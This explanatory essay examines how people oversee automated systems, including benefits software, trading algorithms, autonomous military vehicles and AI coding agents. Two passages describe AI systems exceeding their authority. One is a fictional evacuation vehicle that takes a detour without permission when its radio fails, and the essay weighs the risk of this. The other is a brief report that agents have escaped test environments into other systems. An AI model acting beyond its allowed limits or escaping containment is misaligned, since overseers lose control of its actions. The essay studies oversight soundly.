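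Some of the worst findings may come from unrealistic tests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing a task from their own job. The mammogram study is a clear reason not to rely on this pattern, because it found bias in radiologists reading mammograms. But they were also in a test, where their mistakes could not harm a patient.

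Evidence from real clinics is encouraging but limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received material from a chatbot that had assessed the patient beforehand. A program could not reliably distinguish these physicians' clinical notes from those of physicians who had received nothing. This suggests they were not copying the chatbot's conclusions, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

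Green mentions an exception to his pessimism from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible child abuse to investigate with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk. When some of the scores were wrong, the staff overrode many of them. Unlike the benefits reviewer, they also had the caller's account, which did not go into the score. In the experiment by Ao and colleagues, too, a second look improved the plans only when the reviewer could go back to the original records. A reviewer with separate evidence can catch errors that someone who sees only the machine's summary could not detect, however carefully she reads it.

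Wilson and colleagues list reasons besides accuracy to want a person involved: a person can adapt to circumstances that the designers did not consider, can be held to account, and can give reasons that the applicant can challenge. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, adds empathy. Somebody who loses her benefits may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who can understand it and change the decision, even if the software makes slightly fewer mistakes. But a reviewer with 30 seconds and a summary provides none of this, because she never meets the claimant and can give only the reasons that the software supplies.

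Appeals are much better suited to human review, because claimants help to find the errors. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 claimants appeal, including 60 of the 100 whose decisions were wrong. The same reviewer, just as accurate as before, now corrects 36 errors and wrongly overturns 12 good decisions, so three-quarters of her objections are justified. With only 300 files, she also has time to telephone people. Appeals would still miss errors in the claimant's favour and errors that the claimant doesn't know about.

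## Designing oversight for systems that cannot be fully anticipated

People can oversee an automated system by deciding beforehand what it may do, reviewing each decision before it takes effect, stepping in while the system is working, or repairing the damage afterwards. None of these methods gives them total control, but each needs different information, time and skill, so one may work where another fails.

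### Four ways to oversee a system

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month, or 500 each working day, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to read a file properly.

If a caseworker has to approve every decision, reading the files takes about 3,300 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 24 people. An office with fewer people has to let claims pile up or let caseworkers approve them without reading the file.

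If caseworkers have a veto, the software's decision takes effect after a day unless one of them objects. Five caseworkers can read about 105 files in a seven-hour day, so the other 395 decisions take effect without anyone reading the file. Like command by negation, a veto suits work where delay does more harm than a mistake.

The office can also set limits in advance, such as a ban on cutting anyone's payment by more than a tenth, and have caseworkers read a random sample of decisions afterwards. If a share *q* of all decisions contains a certain kind of error, a sample of *n* files includes at least one of them with probability

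1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Reading 300 files takes 100 hours. If the error affects 1% of decisions, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example, and caseworkers who recognise only 60% of errors have an 84% chance of catching one. If the error affects 0.1% of decisions, the chance that the sample includes an example falls to 26%.

Finally, the office can let the software run but keep the ability to stop it and undo what it did. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more work it takes to repair. After ten working days, staff would have 5,000 decisions to recheck. They can pay a family the money it should have received, but they can't easily undo an eviction.

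| Arrangement | Information | Time | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every decision | The facts of each case | Enough to read every file before anything happens | Telling wrong decisions from right ones, case after case |
| Veto | A warning before each decision takes effect | Enough to notice, judge and object before the deadline | Picking out the few cases worth reading |
| Limits and sampling | Which outcomes are unacceptable, then complete files for the sample | Weeks beforehand, none at the moment of decision | Setting workable limits and recognising errors |
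| Stopping and undoing | A sign of trouble and a record of what the system did | Stopping has to be faster than the harm | Knowing whether it is safe to stop and how to restore things |

### Meaningful human control

In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over them, without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed a definition that also covers civilian systems. It is based on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

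For machines, these tests become two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If either were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

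A system can get good results while relying on the wrong signal. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

By this definition, having a person present is not enough for control, since somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little. Control also doesn't strictly require a last-moment decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with the legal scholar Roorda, who argued that commanders can keep control of an autonomous weapon by following proper targeting procedures before they launch it. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander may follow them all and still misjudge what the weapon can do.

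Tracing can also fail when everyone means well. Suppose programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, which leaves what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap.

The definition leaves open whose reasons the system should track. An agency that wants to save money could build software that refuses doubtful claims, and the software would track the agency's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. Tracking is also hard to verify, because it concerns how the system would behave in situations that have not occurred. Testers can only try the situations they think of, so a system may pass every test and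 still respond to the wrong thing.

### A system faster than any person

*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) gives automated share trading as an example of insufficient control. On 6 May 2010, trading programs contributed to a "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. By 2018, such programs made about three-quarters of all trades on American stock markets, too fast for anyone to follow.

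American regulators later found that a large fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value depended on share prices. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed programs were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume rose while real buyers disappeared, and the rising volume made the fund's program sell faster.

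The program failed the tracking condition because it responded to volume much as the classifier responded to snow. It did better on the tracing condition. Somebody at the fund chose to run it without a price limit and could have foreseen the danger, so part of the responsibility traces back to that choice. But the crash also depended on how the programs of many firms reacted to each other, which nobody at any one firm could have understood.

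No person could have approved or vetoed each trade in time. An automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price then steadied, though many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. A limit set in advance and the ability to undo trades therefore helped when there was no time to approve each one. The pause worked even though the exchange knew nothing about the fund's program, because the rule responded to how far prices might move, whatever the cause. The cancellations were cruder, since somebody who had sold shares at 59% below their earlier price bore the loss.

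### Moving human decisions earlier

If people are too slow to decide during an operation, they can decide more beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes a model from medicine, where patients can use an advance care directive to state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly state what an autonomous system may do while nobody can supervise it. Devitt has in mind large swarms and very fast systems such as cyber defences, but also systems too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as an undersea vehicle on a long patrol. The process would work roughly like this:

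1. The commander practises with the system in simulation, together with legal, technical and operational experts. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that the commander can follow each decision.
2. They write down the missions and conditions the directive covers, the risks the commander accepts, and who is responsible for which behaviour.
3. During the mission, the system compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and acts within its limits.
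4. The system records what it does, so that people can review it afterwards.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean extending mission command to machines. The commander states the aim and the limits, and the machine works out the method. They argue that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and relies on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

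In one fictional example, an unmanned vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle decides for itself to slow down and raise less dust, since this adds only 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without permission. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

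In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article for Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that last-second approval comes too late. By the time an AI system asks a person to approve a strike, it may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few options. Asking for approval at every earlier step would restore those options but sacrifice the speed that made the system attractive. Annett and Giordano would therefore build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that affect every decision.

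Annett and Giordano represent a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy constraints, have low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function strengthens some kinds of behaviour and weakens others as circumstances change. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to turn an instruction such as "avoid harming civilians" into a weight, and they report no test of the idea. Their criticism of last-second approval is more convincing, but it is a reason to involve people earlier, not to drop the final check, since a person who looks just before a strike may see children who were not there when the constraints were written.

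### The foresight that advance limits need

These proposals have people make decisions in advance, when they can think carefully but know less about what will happen. A directive based on scenarios works only if its writers thought of the right ones. Devitt acknowledges that medical directives often fail in this way, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. This is plausible for a robot that searches a tunnel for trapped miners. In war, though, the enemy has a reason to create situations that the directive leaves out. Devitt herself gives the example of a sensor that classifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

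The objection is weaker against limits on outcomes, such as the rule that paused trading, because, like a thermostat, they need no forecast of the cause. Somebody still has to choose the right outcome and be able to measure it reliably. The 5% limit in the evacuation example dealt with a fallen tree without mentioning trees, but the commander's order left open what the vehicle should do if it couldn't report.

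Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as a good example of disciplined initiative. But it also means the limit stopped constraining the vehicle when the radio failed, which may be when a commander most wants it to hold. If an enemy had been waiting along the detour, the same decision would have looked like a machine exceeding its authority. Waiting for an answer was not obviously safe either, since the delay could have killed the soldier. A commander can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which limits a machine may exceed when out of contact, but this also requires some foresight.

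### Saying openly what operators cannot control

The psychologist Gudela Grote proposes that designers assume from the start that nobody can fully control a complex system, and systematically tell operators where their control ends. Designers usually reason that operators must stay in control because they are responsible for the result. Grote argues that this reasoning can turn people into the weak point of the system by making them responsible for things they cannot influence. For example, a caseworker's screen might show a notice that she cannot check the claimant's income because the figure comes directly from the tax authority.

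Responsibility for the parts that operators can't control would then pass to designers, regulators and the organisation using the system. This could keep caseworkers out of the moral crumple zone, but only if somebody else accepts the responsibility. Otherwise, a software company could treat the notice as a disclaimer and leave the claimant with nobody to hold to account. The tracing condition suggests requiring, as a safeguard, that a named person understand and accept the risk of each uncontrolled part. Grote's proposal also can't reveal gaps that the designers haven't noticed.

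### How people supervise AI agents in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and command lines, have made these choices routine. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent gets, however capable it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework for making that decision. It distinguishes delegation from dividing up a task because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility.

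How closely someone should supervise an agent depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is easy to reverse, with sending it, which is not. Tasks also differ in how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so there is little need to trust the agent that wrote it, but open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by events. They allow fixed checkpoints in stable conditions, but in uncertain ones they recommend that agents call in a person when needed.

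That recommendation does not require predicting where trouble will occur, but it depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues see a particular danger in long chains of delegation, where each agent carries out any request that breaks no obvious rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain unquestioned. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests, and they say organisations need to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors.

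Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people supervised the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

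The change in interruptions is weak evidence of closer monitoring. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. When they stop approving each action, they may interrupt more even if they pay no more attention than before. The Decoder summarises the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary help with the work, and the figures don't show how many prevented harm.

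Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when nobody is watching, although Anthropic notes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified the actions, often with little information about the wider system, and Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules.

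Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't necessarily check its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete files, or an agent can read a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than others, so awareness of the danger is not enough to prevent it. The survey can't explain why, and its participants were not a representative sample.

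In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one developer admitted approving requests without much thought when rushed. Another had put certain folders and commands off limits before the agent started. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved firm limits on agents, visible actions or reversible effects.

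Such limits can also fail. Agents have got out of test environments and into other systems, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### An automated benefits system

The benefits office can combine several of these arrangements. Suppose an employer switches its staff from monthly to four-weekly pay. Once a year, two paydays fall in the same month, and the software records their income as doubled. It wrongly proposes to stop 400 families' benefits that month, which adds about 20 cases each working day to the usual 40 refusals. Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, had a similar problem with people whose employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend. Four mothers won a case about it in the Court of Appeal in 2020.

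The office sets two limits. The software may approve ordinary payments, but only a caseworker may refuse or stop one, and everything pauses if the software proposes more than 80 refusals in a day. Reading 60 refusals takes 20 hours, which three caseworkers can manage in a day, but 60 is too few to trigger the pause. If the file shows only the monthly total, caseworkers will see the same doubled income as the software and agree with it. Neither limit prevents payments that are too high.

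Caseworkers therefore also decide 300 random claims a month from scratch, using payslips and without seeing the software's answer. About 12 of these claims should involve the payday fault, so the caseworkers are very likely to find it. The exercise also keeps them in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would consider this part of control, since people must be able to do their share when needed. A fault that affects only ten claims a month would probably not appear in the sample.

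Once somebody has found the fault, the office needs a fallback. A train can usually stop safely, but stopping benefits could leave families without food. The office therefore keeps paying existing claimants last month's amount and gives new ones a provisional payment. If the software is out of service for a week, 2,500 claims build up, and five caseworkers who do nothing else need almost five weeks to clear them, so the fallback has to last that long. It will overpay some people and underpay others whose needs have just increased, and it doesn't start until someone notices the problem.

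Appeals can reveal faults that the office's own checks missed. Each refusal letter shows the income figure and the paydays behind it, so a claimant can see that the software counted two wages. Her payments continue until someone decides her appeal. If she wins, the office searches for every other claim with the same pattern, so one appeal can help 400 families, including those who never complained. Appeals are much less likely to reveal a fault that claimants can't see in their own letters, such as software that requires more evidence from one ethnic group than another.

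The office also investigates serious incidents, such as an eviction after a wrongful refusal, and any fault behind several successful appeals. Investigators reconstruct the software's inputs and decisions, estimate how many people were affected, and ask who had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. A named official is responsible for paying what the office owes and changing the system. The review comes too late for a family that has already lost its home, and investigators can use only the records someone chose to keep.

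The office could average income over two months to reduce the effect of the extra payday, but then someone who has just lost her job would still appear to earn half her old wage. Testing the new rule on last year's claims would reveal this problem, as long as the testers check the claims of people who lost their jobs.
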